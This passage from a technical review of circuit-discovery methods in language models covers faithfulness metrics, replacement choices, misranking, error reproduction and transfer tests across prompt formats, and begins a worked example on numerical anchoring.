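| How the edges were ranked | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, harder ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|
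| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too costly |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients over the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The integrated-gradients method of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov did best on average. Surprisingly, it did far better than exact patching on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, but they also point out that the effect of replacing one edge may not predict the effect of replacing thousands together.

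CMD gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, and only 1% of it lies below the 1% mark. If a method's circuits recovered none of the behaviour with up to 1% of the edges and all of it with 2% or more, its CMD would be roughly 0.015. Scores of 0.01 to 0.03 don't show whether the smallest circuits work, so the whole curve is worth plotting.

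*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that oppose the answer. Adding these components to a small circuit first lowers its faithfulness. But the full model contains them too, so a circuit meant to explain the model's behaviour must eventually include them. The penalty is a problem mainly at sizes where the circuit does not yet contain the components they counteract.

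A shared task at the BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop invited researchers to submit new methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight from three teams. The best results came from these approaches:

- **Combining methods.** One team averaged the edge scores from four methods. This raised CPR on the indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with integrated gradients over the input.
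- **Dropping unstable edges.** Another team redrew the training data repeatedly and removed edges whose scores changed sign. CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, colour questions on Llama-3.1, it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.
- **Scoring whole paths.** The third team scored complete paths from input to output. On the indirect-object task, CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

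A method that works on the most studied model may fail on another. Each test set for the colour questions has only 50 items, so small differences between the better methods mean little there. Because the prompts and replacements are fixed, later studies can reuse the published baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this for a newer attribution method.

### How the replacement changes the score

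MIB sets a rule for what replaces the activations outside the circuit, a choice that otherwise varies between researchers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found no two that used the same procedure. They then varied the test of Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

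| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Use activations from a single sentence instead of an average | lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more sentences | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections, or edges, at particular positions, so the closest test of their claim is to replace edges while taking those positions into account. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges if they had seen such a result.

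The averages also hid large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, probably where the full model gave the two names almost equal probability.

The choice of replacement value even determines which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known exactly. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs each character's position, which it receives along an edge from the input. Positions are the same in every input of a given length, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another input of that length changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so the circuit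 must then include the edge.

Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model. The algorithms replaced activations with values from other inputs, but the "true" circuit assumed they were replaced with zero, so all three algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues corrected this mismatch and made all three work on edges, the algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

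For the John and Mary sentence, Miller and colleagues recommend using zeros as the replacement if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages if it should include only what determines which name. Researchers should therefore state which replacement they used when they report a faithfulness score.

### When a worse circuit scores higher

A score that depends on the procedure could still be useful if it put circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit, they measured two things on separate sets of 100 prompts:

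- **Faithfulness**, as the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. Lower divergence counts as higher faithfulness.
- **Behaviour**, usually as the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, with replacements from other prompts.

They call a pair misranked if the circuit with worse behaviour has the higher faithfulness.

The first experiment used no search algorithm. Geng and colleagues started with known circuits for 14 tasks, four in ordinary language models and ten in small models trained to contain a particular circuit. They swapped between one component and 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit, which kept the size constant. These are the results for the four language-model tasks, calculated from the study's counts over about 50,500 pairs of edited circuits:

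| What replaces the rest of the model when measuring faithfulness | Misranked pairs | Misranked pairs with a behaviour gap of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Average activations | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Zeros | 32.1% | 21.0% |

When activations were replaced with zeros, the score misranked 53% of the circuit pairs on the greater-than task, and the circuit it ranked higher gave valid answers about 26 percentage points less often on average. When they were replaced with activations from other prompts, serious misrankings were rare. However, the behaviour measure also uses activations from other prompts, which favours them in this comparison, so the result does not prove that they are the right choice in general.

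The second experiment used circuits from four automated methods, each run 30 times per task. With activations from other prompts, the score misranked 13% to 24% of the pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the method, but the average behaviour gap was only one to two points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so one point is three answers out of 300, and chance could easily reverse the order of two circuits that close. The experiment shows that faithfulness is not a reliable way to choose between circuits of similar quality, but it gives less reason to doubt a large difference in the score.

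Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The replacements change the input that components inside the circuit receive from outside it. For example, a component that works like an AND gate stays off if one of its two inputs comes from outside the circuit and the test sets that input to zero. Another circuit may score higher just because it depends less on what the test removed.

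To test this explanation, they took 100 pairs that the score misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They restored the full model's signals on some of the edges outside the circuits and checked whether the ranking changed. In 96 cases, they found a set of edges that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of edges was enough.

This is fairly strong evidence that the replaced signals matter. But the search tried up to 50 sets of edges per pair, and many pairs were close, so some reversals may have been easy to find. The figure would be easier to judge if we knew how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues caution that restored signals can contain information the circuit would not compute itself, so they do not propose restoration as a new score.

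### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

A circuit can also get a high score by succeeding where the full model fails. Average scores make this hard to detect when the model is usually right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 indirect-object sentences. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of its errors.

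Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for the sentences that the model got right and wrong:

| Circuit | Replacement | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | other prompts | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, 402 edges | average | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
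| | other prompts | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| Integrated gradients, 6,498 edges | average | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | other prompts | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Learned selection, about 260 edges | average | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| | other prompts | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. The best figure for reproducing errors was 51.4%, about what guessing would achieve. None of the three automated methods exceeded this, even though they searched for circuits that match the model's whole output distribution, including its errors. Faithfulness scores do not reveal this failure, since the learned selection scored almost exactly 1 with replacements from other prompts but reproduced fewer than a fifth of the errors.

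Circuits may reproduce a model's errors less often than its correct answers because errors tend to be close decisions, which any disturbance can reverse. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had similar margins. In one test on the harder ARC questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1's edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but on only 46.7% of the correct answers with matching margins. The close margins therefore explained the whole gap in that test. On the indirect-object task, some of the gap remained for every circuit in the table.

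The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less reliably than correct answers. Gemma-2 got 38% of the harder ARC questions wrong in the data used to find its circuits, but a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate test with Conmy and colleagues' algorithm on the indirect-object task, giving errors half the total weight raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

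Zhang and colleagues then looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing. They made 63 additions, each a head at a particular position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. Agreement on the model's 225 errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of matching structure reached 17% to 41% on the errors. Much of the gain therefore depended on which heads they added, although the larger circuit is much less compact.

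Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced only what these heads read from a word such as "bone" with what they would read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences whose errors the larger circuit reproduced but the original circuit did not. The object should not affect who receives it, but it changed how strongly the S-inhibition heads steered the model away from the repeated name. The original circuit explains how GPT-2 small finds the right name but omits the object's influence, which sometimes causes the model to choose the wrong name.

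### Separating selection from evaluation

All these tests are less informative if the researcher used the same measurements to choose the circuit. Suppose 100 circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and measuring it on a small set of prompts adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score will be about 0.93, but that circuit's expected score on new prompts is still 0.80.

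Testing a circuit on new prompts cannot correct a fault in the metric. If a researcher uses the logit difference to choose edges that help the right answer, the circuit will tend to leave out components that oppose that answer, and omitting them will also raise the logit difference in the final test. The choice of replacement activations can introduce the same circularity. In MIB, circuits found with reference-prompt activations scored better than those found with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also evaluates circuits with reference-prompt activations.

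Four checks address different parts of the problem:

1. **Use held-out pairs.** Divide the pairs into one set for finding circuits, one for choosing the size or threshold, and one for a single final test. Keep a pair and its copy with the names swapped in the same set. MIB goes further with a private test set, whose indirect-object sentences contain names and objects that appear in none of the public data.
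2. **Add a second metric and a second replacement.** KL divergence and answer agreement are both useful alongside the logit difference, but changing only the metric isn't enough. Among the automatically found circuits for language models, Geng and colleagues found that KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all preferred the worse circuit in 8.5% of comparisons. All three scores came from the same altered runs, so the researcher should also repeat the test with a different replacement.
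3. **Compare with random circuits of equal size.** Randomly chosen edges are easy to beat, because a small set of them rarely connects the prompt to the output. A harder control swaps part of the circuit for random outside edges. When Geng and colleagues did this to the indirect-object circuit, agreement with the model fell from 99% to 95% after they swapped 5% of the edges, and to 66% after 20%. If agreement had stayed at 99%, the choice of edges would have mattered little.
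4. **Score the model's errors separately.** Count an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. With more than two options, also record how often the circuit gives the right answer and how often it gives a different wrong one. The number of errors belongs next to the percentage. Zhang and colleagues left out two MIB tasks on which the full model made only seven and five errors, since a single error would have shifted the result by 14 or 20 points.

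## Testing whether the result holds beyond the chosen prompts

Held-out pairs from the same template show only that a circuit works on new sentences of a familiar kind. Researchers usually want to conclude more. Suppose that a trace of "44 + 22 =" against "44 − 22 =" picks out a set of neurons. That result could be used to support any of three claims:

- **Pair claim:** the neurons affect the answer on pairs of this form.
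- **Task claim:** they affect the answer whenever the model adds or subtracts, however the problem is worded.
- **Capability claim:** they carry the model's ability to do arithmetic. They should then also matter when the numbers are written as words or in another language, and matter much less for tasks without arithmetic.

The trace and the faithfulness score support only the pair claim. To test a broader claim, a researcher can repeat the trace on new prompts and compare the components it finds with the original ones, or run a transfer test, which keeps the original components fixed and measures their effect on new prompts. The two approaches can disagree because different components may perform the same function, and a given set of components may perform more than one.

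### When rewording moves the trace

Tracing the same fact with a differently worded prompt can give a very different layer. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, and tests it on GPT-2 XL with the noise method of Meng and colleagues. The trace located "Paris" at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For a fact about the Space Needle in Seattle, the traced layer moved from 18 to 14.

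These are single prompts, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. If several layers have similar effects, a small change can also move the curve's peak a long way while the rest of the curve stays much the same. Averaging over many rewordings would show whether the fact really lacks a stable location.

The location matters to researchers who edit facts by changing the weights of one layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where causal tracing peaks is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. Consistent with this, Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL to Germany by editing layer 17, the default in their software, and got similar results by editing layer 7, which a trace would have suggested. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model normally stores the fact in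 the edited layer.

A component that appears in every trace may still do different things on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced indirect-object sentences one at a time, without reference prompts. For each attention head, the method finds the signals from earlier components that made the head attend to a particular token. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the recipient was named first or second. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentences, such as whether they began with "While" or "Then".

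One name mover head in GPT-2 small belonged to both groups but received very different signals in each. When the recipient was named second, four heads marked that name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient was named first, the name mover head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. These descriptions are only suggestive because a language model wrote and judged them, but the difference in the signals does not depend on them. Finding the same heads across templates is therefore not enough to show that the mechanism is the same.

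### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines the opposite case, in which different circuits apparently perform the same computation. The task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. In the reference prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so there is no cue for which word to copy.

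The study varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. It used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it ran Conmy and colleagues' circuit-finding algorithm on three samples of prompts per condition. This gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 samples).

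The models seemed at first to handle rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words.

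To find out whether the differences mattered, the study started from a core of edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. If those edges performed a computation specific to that band, they should help there and do little elsewhere. The comparison uses a simple ratio:

transfer efficiency = average accuracy gain on the other conditions / accuracy gain on the edges' own condition

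In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model, which was poor at the task to begin with.

Repeated searches within one band also found different edges. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples. The model may have several routes that can do the same job, so small differences in the data can decide which one the algorithm keeps. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the accuracy in the four larger models, which makes them a better description of the mechanism than any single circuit.

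The study also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. It copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and checked whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. Models with at least 160 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time. The success rate for copying between bands was within 0.4 points of the rate for copying within a band.

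Each edge's own band still had a small advantage of about 2 to 3 points. The study attributes this to the replacement activations, because the advantage disappeared when zeros replaced the activations outside the circuit. But zeros also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little to compare. With average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in Pythia-410M it rose from 1.6 to 6.8 points. The bands may therefore differ slightly, although they clearly share the main computation.

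A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% across the three bands matched for word length. The larger circuits for rare words did not reappear, so that pattern is probably specific to the copying task.

### The positive control

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have found a real one. To check this, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* built a task that a model solves in one of two known ways, depending on the first token of the prompt. With one cue token, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. With the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table of token pairs memorised in training.

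The study trained ten small transformers with different random starting weights, and seven learned both rules almost perfectly. It then checked whether the rules used different parts of the network. In six of the seven, switching off the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged copying but not the memorised table, and switching off the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The circuit search used only these six models and followed the same procedure as the main experiment.

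| Circuits compared | Edge overlap (shared / total edges) | Result when tested on each other's data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, same frequency band | 0.385 | no loss of accuracy |
| Pythia-1.4B, different bands | 0.366 | transfer efficiency 97% |
| Two-rule models, same rule | 0.789 | almost no loss of accuracy |
| Two-rule models, different rules | 0.211 | transfer efficiency −6% |

The Pythia circuits overlapped little even within a band, so low overlap alone would have been weak evidence of a different mechanism. Transfer clearly distinguished circuits with different mechanisms from those that merely had low overlap. In the two-rule models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

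The control shows that the procedure can detect a difference as large as the one between copying with attention heads and recall with MLPs. It is weaker evidence that the procedure can distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their components. Each edge in the circuits is also either present at every token position or absent from all of them, so the procedure could miss a difference between bands that use the same edge at different positions.

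### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Source-level faithfulness tests can make circuits look more alike, and more complete, than they are. They leave intact every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, whereas edge-level tests leave only the selected edges intact. If a head sends its output along 40 edges and the circuit contains two of them, an edge-level test replaces the signal on the other 38, but a source-level test keeps all 40.

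*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two scores for the core shared by all five conditions. Source-level accuracy was 22 points higher than the other score in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B (about 97% versus about 12%). The 97% figure alone would suggest that the core was almost complete, although most of that performance came from edges that the algorithm had not selected.

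The 85 points come from an unusually strict core, so the gap for an ordinary circuit may be smaller. Miller and colleagues' tests of the indirect-object circuit also showed that source-level scores are not always higher. The evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who says that particular connections form the mechanism needs an edge-level score, while one who only lists heads can test whole heads.

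### Heads that pass the usual checks but do not transfer

The copying study tested whether a circuit still works on other inputs. A stricter test is whether one component's activation can transfer a specific operation to another prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied this test to attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

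Quirke selected heads by setting their output to zero and looking for those whose loss damaged one kind of prompt much more than the others. The selected heads then went through further checks. For clock times in Qwen, the results were as follows:

| Check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | set five heads to zero | the right answer's log-probability fell by 1.875 on clock times and by at most 0.486 on other prompts |
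| Decodability | predict the kind of task from the activations of the selected heads | 77% to 91% accuracy across Qwen's head sets |
| Repair | give the leading head its normal output back, only at the prompt's tokens | 82% of the damage repaired |
| Transfer | copy that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | the source prompt's answer gained 1.209, but a control patch with no change of operation gave a gain of 1.338 |

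The transfer test doesn't support the idea that the head specifies which operation to perform, though the first three results together might suggest it. The patch raised the score no more than the control did, so the head apparently carried general information about its prompt rather than the instruction to add.

The repair check is also a limited test of what a head does, because restoring the head's normal output at every position would undo the damage completely, whatever its function. Restoring the output at only some positions shows where it is needed, but not what it means.

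Quirke ran this test on eight heads or sets of heads that had passed the first three checks, and none transferred its operation. In five cases the patch barely changed the score or moved it in the wrong direction, and in the other three the controls moved it too. The full set of tests covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type.

The transfer test is a form of activation patching, so a component found by patching has already passed the basic version of the test, but it may not have been tested with controls. One control uses a source prompt with different wording but the same operation as the target. Another uses a source prompt with the same answer but a different operation. If either control moves the metric as much as the real patch, the effect does not come from the operation.

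A transfer can fail even if the model contains the information, because the target prompt still asks for subtraction, and other heads can attend to that instruction and outweigh the patched one. Quirke's positive controls show how much this may matter. A vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

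In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a patch did override the instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a suitable internal state. The patched heads may therefore have carried the operation in a form too weak to override the rest of the prompt.

### Selected units against other units

Quirke's controls changed the source prompt, but a control can also change the components. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of control to a method borrowed from brain imaging. The method runs a model on two sets of prompts and selects the units whose activations differ most. Like a probe, it can select units that do not influence the answer.

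To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, the study contrasted ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. To find units for mathematics, it contrasted hard sums with easy ones. It then set three groups of units to zero in turn: the 1% with the highest values, the 1% with the lowest, and a random 1%, drawn 15 times. The study covered 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

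If the method had found the units behind each ability, switching off the top group should have done the most damage. But it did not do significantly more damage than switching off the bottom and random groups on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, switching off the bottom group did significantly more damage than switching off either of the others. Also unexpectedly, accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks fell further after switching off the "mathematics" units than after switching off the "theory-of-mind" units.

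One possible reason is that the contrasts were too narrow. Ten stories per condition may differ in ways unrelated to belief. The hard sums involved only addition and subtraction, while the benchmarks also covered algebra and geometry. Setting a unit to zero can also do general damage if the unit is usually active, regardless of how much it responds to the contrast.

The bottom group may also have been an imperfect control, because a unit with a strongly negative difference between the two conditions responds to the contrast as much as one with a strongly positive difference. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a study of theory of mind and language use in context, avoids this problem. Its control units are the ones with differences closest to zero among those without a statistically significant difference, and there are as many of them as there are selected units.

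These results do not show that patching has the same weakness, since patching measures an effect on the output from the start. A single before-and-after comparison is still not enough. If a researcher had switched off only the "mathematics" units and tested only mathematics, a drop in accuracy would have looked like confirmation.

### From digits to words

If certain components implement a capability, the same components should matter when only the format changes. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. To make the reference prompt, they swapped every plus and minus sign.

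The models were much worse with words, which creates a difficulty for the metric. If a model answers "forty-four plus twenty-two" with 68, a metric based on the right answer, 66, traces what would have produced an answer the model did not give. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers to both prompts. If it answers 68 to the addition and 20 to the subtraction, the metric is:

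m = log P(68) − log P(20)

This is high on the addition prompt and low on the subtraction prompt, whether or not the answers are right. For longer answers, they added up the log-probabilities of the tokens. They had to drop items where the two prompts got the same answer or differed in token length.

For each format, they used attribution patching to estimate the effect of every MLP neuron at the last token and took the top 1% as the circuit. The table gives median accuracy across the models and average overlap with the circuit for digits. The last column converts the overlap into the fraction of neurons that two equal-sized circuits share.

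| Format | Accuracy | Overlap with digits | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | about 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | about 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | about 13% |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have only about 1% of their members in common, so the circuits overlap far more than chance would predict, though most of their neurons still differ. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but the Italian correlation was not significant.

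These correlations could also arise because a model trained on more English text has both better English arithmetic and a more similar circuit. De Varda and colleagues' comparison of individual problems is less open to this objection because it stays within one model and one language. For each problem, they added up the estimated effects of the neurons in the circuit for digits. Problems with a higher total were more often correct, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. When the total was low, the answer was almost always wrong, but a high total did not guarantee a right answer.

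They also checked the estimates with real patches, copying the digit circuit's activations from the original problem into the sign-swapped one and measuring how much of the preference this restored. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, patching restored more of the preference on problems the model solved correctly, and the link between restoration and correctness was significant in 32. The link was much weaker for the same number of random neurons in each layer.

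This is good evidence that the circuit for digits is related to success on problems written in words, but it does not show that the circuit causes that success. The model might both use the circuit more on easier problems and solve them more often. In Llama-3.1-8B, use of the circuit still helped to predict correct answers after accounting for two measures of the model's confidence. But one of these measures, the uncertainty of the next-token distribution, explained about as much of the variation as the circuit did in English, and considerably more in Spanish and Italian.

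A circuit found on problems the model got wrong was much less useful. In the same model, a circuit based on 1,600 correctly solved problems in digits had correlations of 0.30 to 0.38 with success in words, compared with −0.05 to 0.11 for a circuit based on 400 problems it got wrong. The smaller sample could explain some of the gap. Still, it seems better to trace the format in which the model performs well, then test those components on the formats in which it performs worse.

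### From symbols to sentences

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested a larger change in material. They gave Pythia-410M rows of the symbols B and C and measured how the number of each changed the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. To be chosen, a small set of attention heads had to remove the effect of the counts when switched off, and reproduce it in both directions when patched with the heads' average output from the opposite count.

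The heads that Li and colleagues selected still mattered for counts not used in the selection, but their effect depended much more on the order of the symbols. For each order, they chose eight heads and scored how well patching them reproduced the effect in another order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than no patch. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so patching some sets made the match much worse than leaving the model unpatched.

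The next test used English prompts. Each contained 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and a question about whether more of them supported one state than the other. Eight heads had been chosen using only yes-or-no prompts with symbols. Switching them off lowered accuracy on the English prompts by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

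The heads clearly matter beyond the symbols, but they may not weigh evidence. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so heads that help the model choose between those two words would affect both. Testing the heads on an unrelated yes-or-no task would help distinguish these explanations.

### A test plan

This plan combines the controls from these studies. The researcher first fixes the list of components, their token positions, the replacement activations and the metric. Choosing new components for each test would show only that the method finds some every time, and would leave untested whether the original components still matter.

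| Test | Example for a circuit found on "44 + 22 =" | Result that supports a wider claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | "What is 44 plus 22?" and several other templates | a similar effect in each template, not just on average |
| New formats | number words, another language | a clear effect on problems that the model can solve |
| Second contrast | change a number instead of the sign | the effect appears where the claimed role predicts it |
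| Unrelated tasks | recall a year, count letters, answer a grammar question | a much smaller effect, even when the answer is also a number |
| Matched random components | the same number and type of components from the same layers | the selected components have a larger effect than nearly all random sets |

Rewording the prompts tests whether the result holds for the task, while new formats and unrelated tasks test whether it holds for the capability. Comparing the effect of changing the operator sign with that of changing a number helps to identify what the components do. If they select the operation, changing the sign should affect them strongly and changing a number should affect them little. If they calculate the result, both changes should affect them.

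A test in a new format should measure the intact model's accuracy in that format. If the model solves 18% of problems in Spanish, switching off components can lower its accuracy by at most 18 points, so the same drop is a larger share of its starting accuracy there than in a format where it solves 87%. Testing only problems that the intact model solves removes most of this difference in starting accuracy.

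Random sets give a simple significance test. If r of n random sets have an effect at least as large as the selected set, the p-value is:

p = (1 + r) / (1 + n)

If patching the selected components has a larger effect than patching any of 99 random sets, p is 0.01. With only 15 random sets, p cannot fall below about 0.06 for a single model. The random components should have similar typical activations to the selected ones, because otherwise the comparison may mostly reflect how much signal each patch removes.

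The random sets also help to measure how specific an effect is. Suppose that switching off the selected components has these invented results:

| Task | Accuracy lost, selected components | Accuracy lost, random components | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 40 points | 5 points | 35 points |
| Recalling the year of an event | 30 points | 4 points | 26 points |

The components matter far more for addition than random components do. But most of that difference also appears on a task without arithmetic, so the components may mainly help the model output numbers. The addition results alone would have seemed to support the capability claim.

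If a new trace finds different components, the researcher can test each set on the other's prompts before concluding that the mechanism has changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches on separate samples, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. If the original components have no effect on new prompts, a positive control can show whether the test was able to detect an effect. For example, patching the whole residual stream at the same layer and position should change the answer. If it doesn't, the model may handle the information at another position in the new prompts, and the failed transfer is not evidence against the original components.

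## A worked example on numerical anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. People who have just seen a high number tend to guess higher than people who have seen a low one. Language models show a similar effect. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) started from a set of questions and traced the effect to a circuit in four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their study uses most of the steps described so far, and it shows how an early choice limits what the final circuit can mean.

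### The questions and the prompt pairs

Owusu and colleagues took 100 questions from a public dataset of anchoring experiments on people. Each question has a true answer, a low anchor and a high anchor, such as 27 days with anchors of 15 and 49. They made every question multiple choice with nine options (the true answer, both anchors and values in between) and told the model to reply with only a letter. Letters are especially useful for the Qwen models, which split numbers into digits.

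Each anchored prompt has a sentence before the question about a slot machine that stopped on one of the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." Each anchored prompt has its own control, which replaces the anchor with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens.

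Owusu and colleagues traced four rotations of each list to balance the order of the options, which gives 400 pairs per anchor direction. Each value appears under only four of the nine letters, but a fixed preference for a letter should cancel because both prompts in a pair use the same order. The 400 pairs come from only 100 questions, so they are not independent.

The number of options matters more. The table shows the share of questions on which the low anchor lowered the model's estimate and the high anchor raised it:

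| Model | 2 options | 5 options | 9 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen-Instruct | 2% | 40% | 66% |
| Llama | 87% | 76% | 85% |
| Llama-Instruct | 38% | 42% | 58% |

With two options, a high anchor even lowered Qwen-Instruct's average estimate by 42% of the range between the options. Tracing requires a behaviour to explain, so nine options are a sensible choice, but the table shows that the effect depends heavily on the format. Owusu and colleagues don't report filtering the questions, so the traces of the instruction-tuned models include many questions without the full effect.

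### Which prompt is "clean"

Owusu and colleagues call the control prompt "clean" and the anchored prompt "corrupted". In this report, the anchored prompt is the selected prompt, because anchoring appears on it, and the control is the reference prompt.

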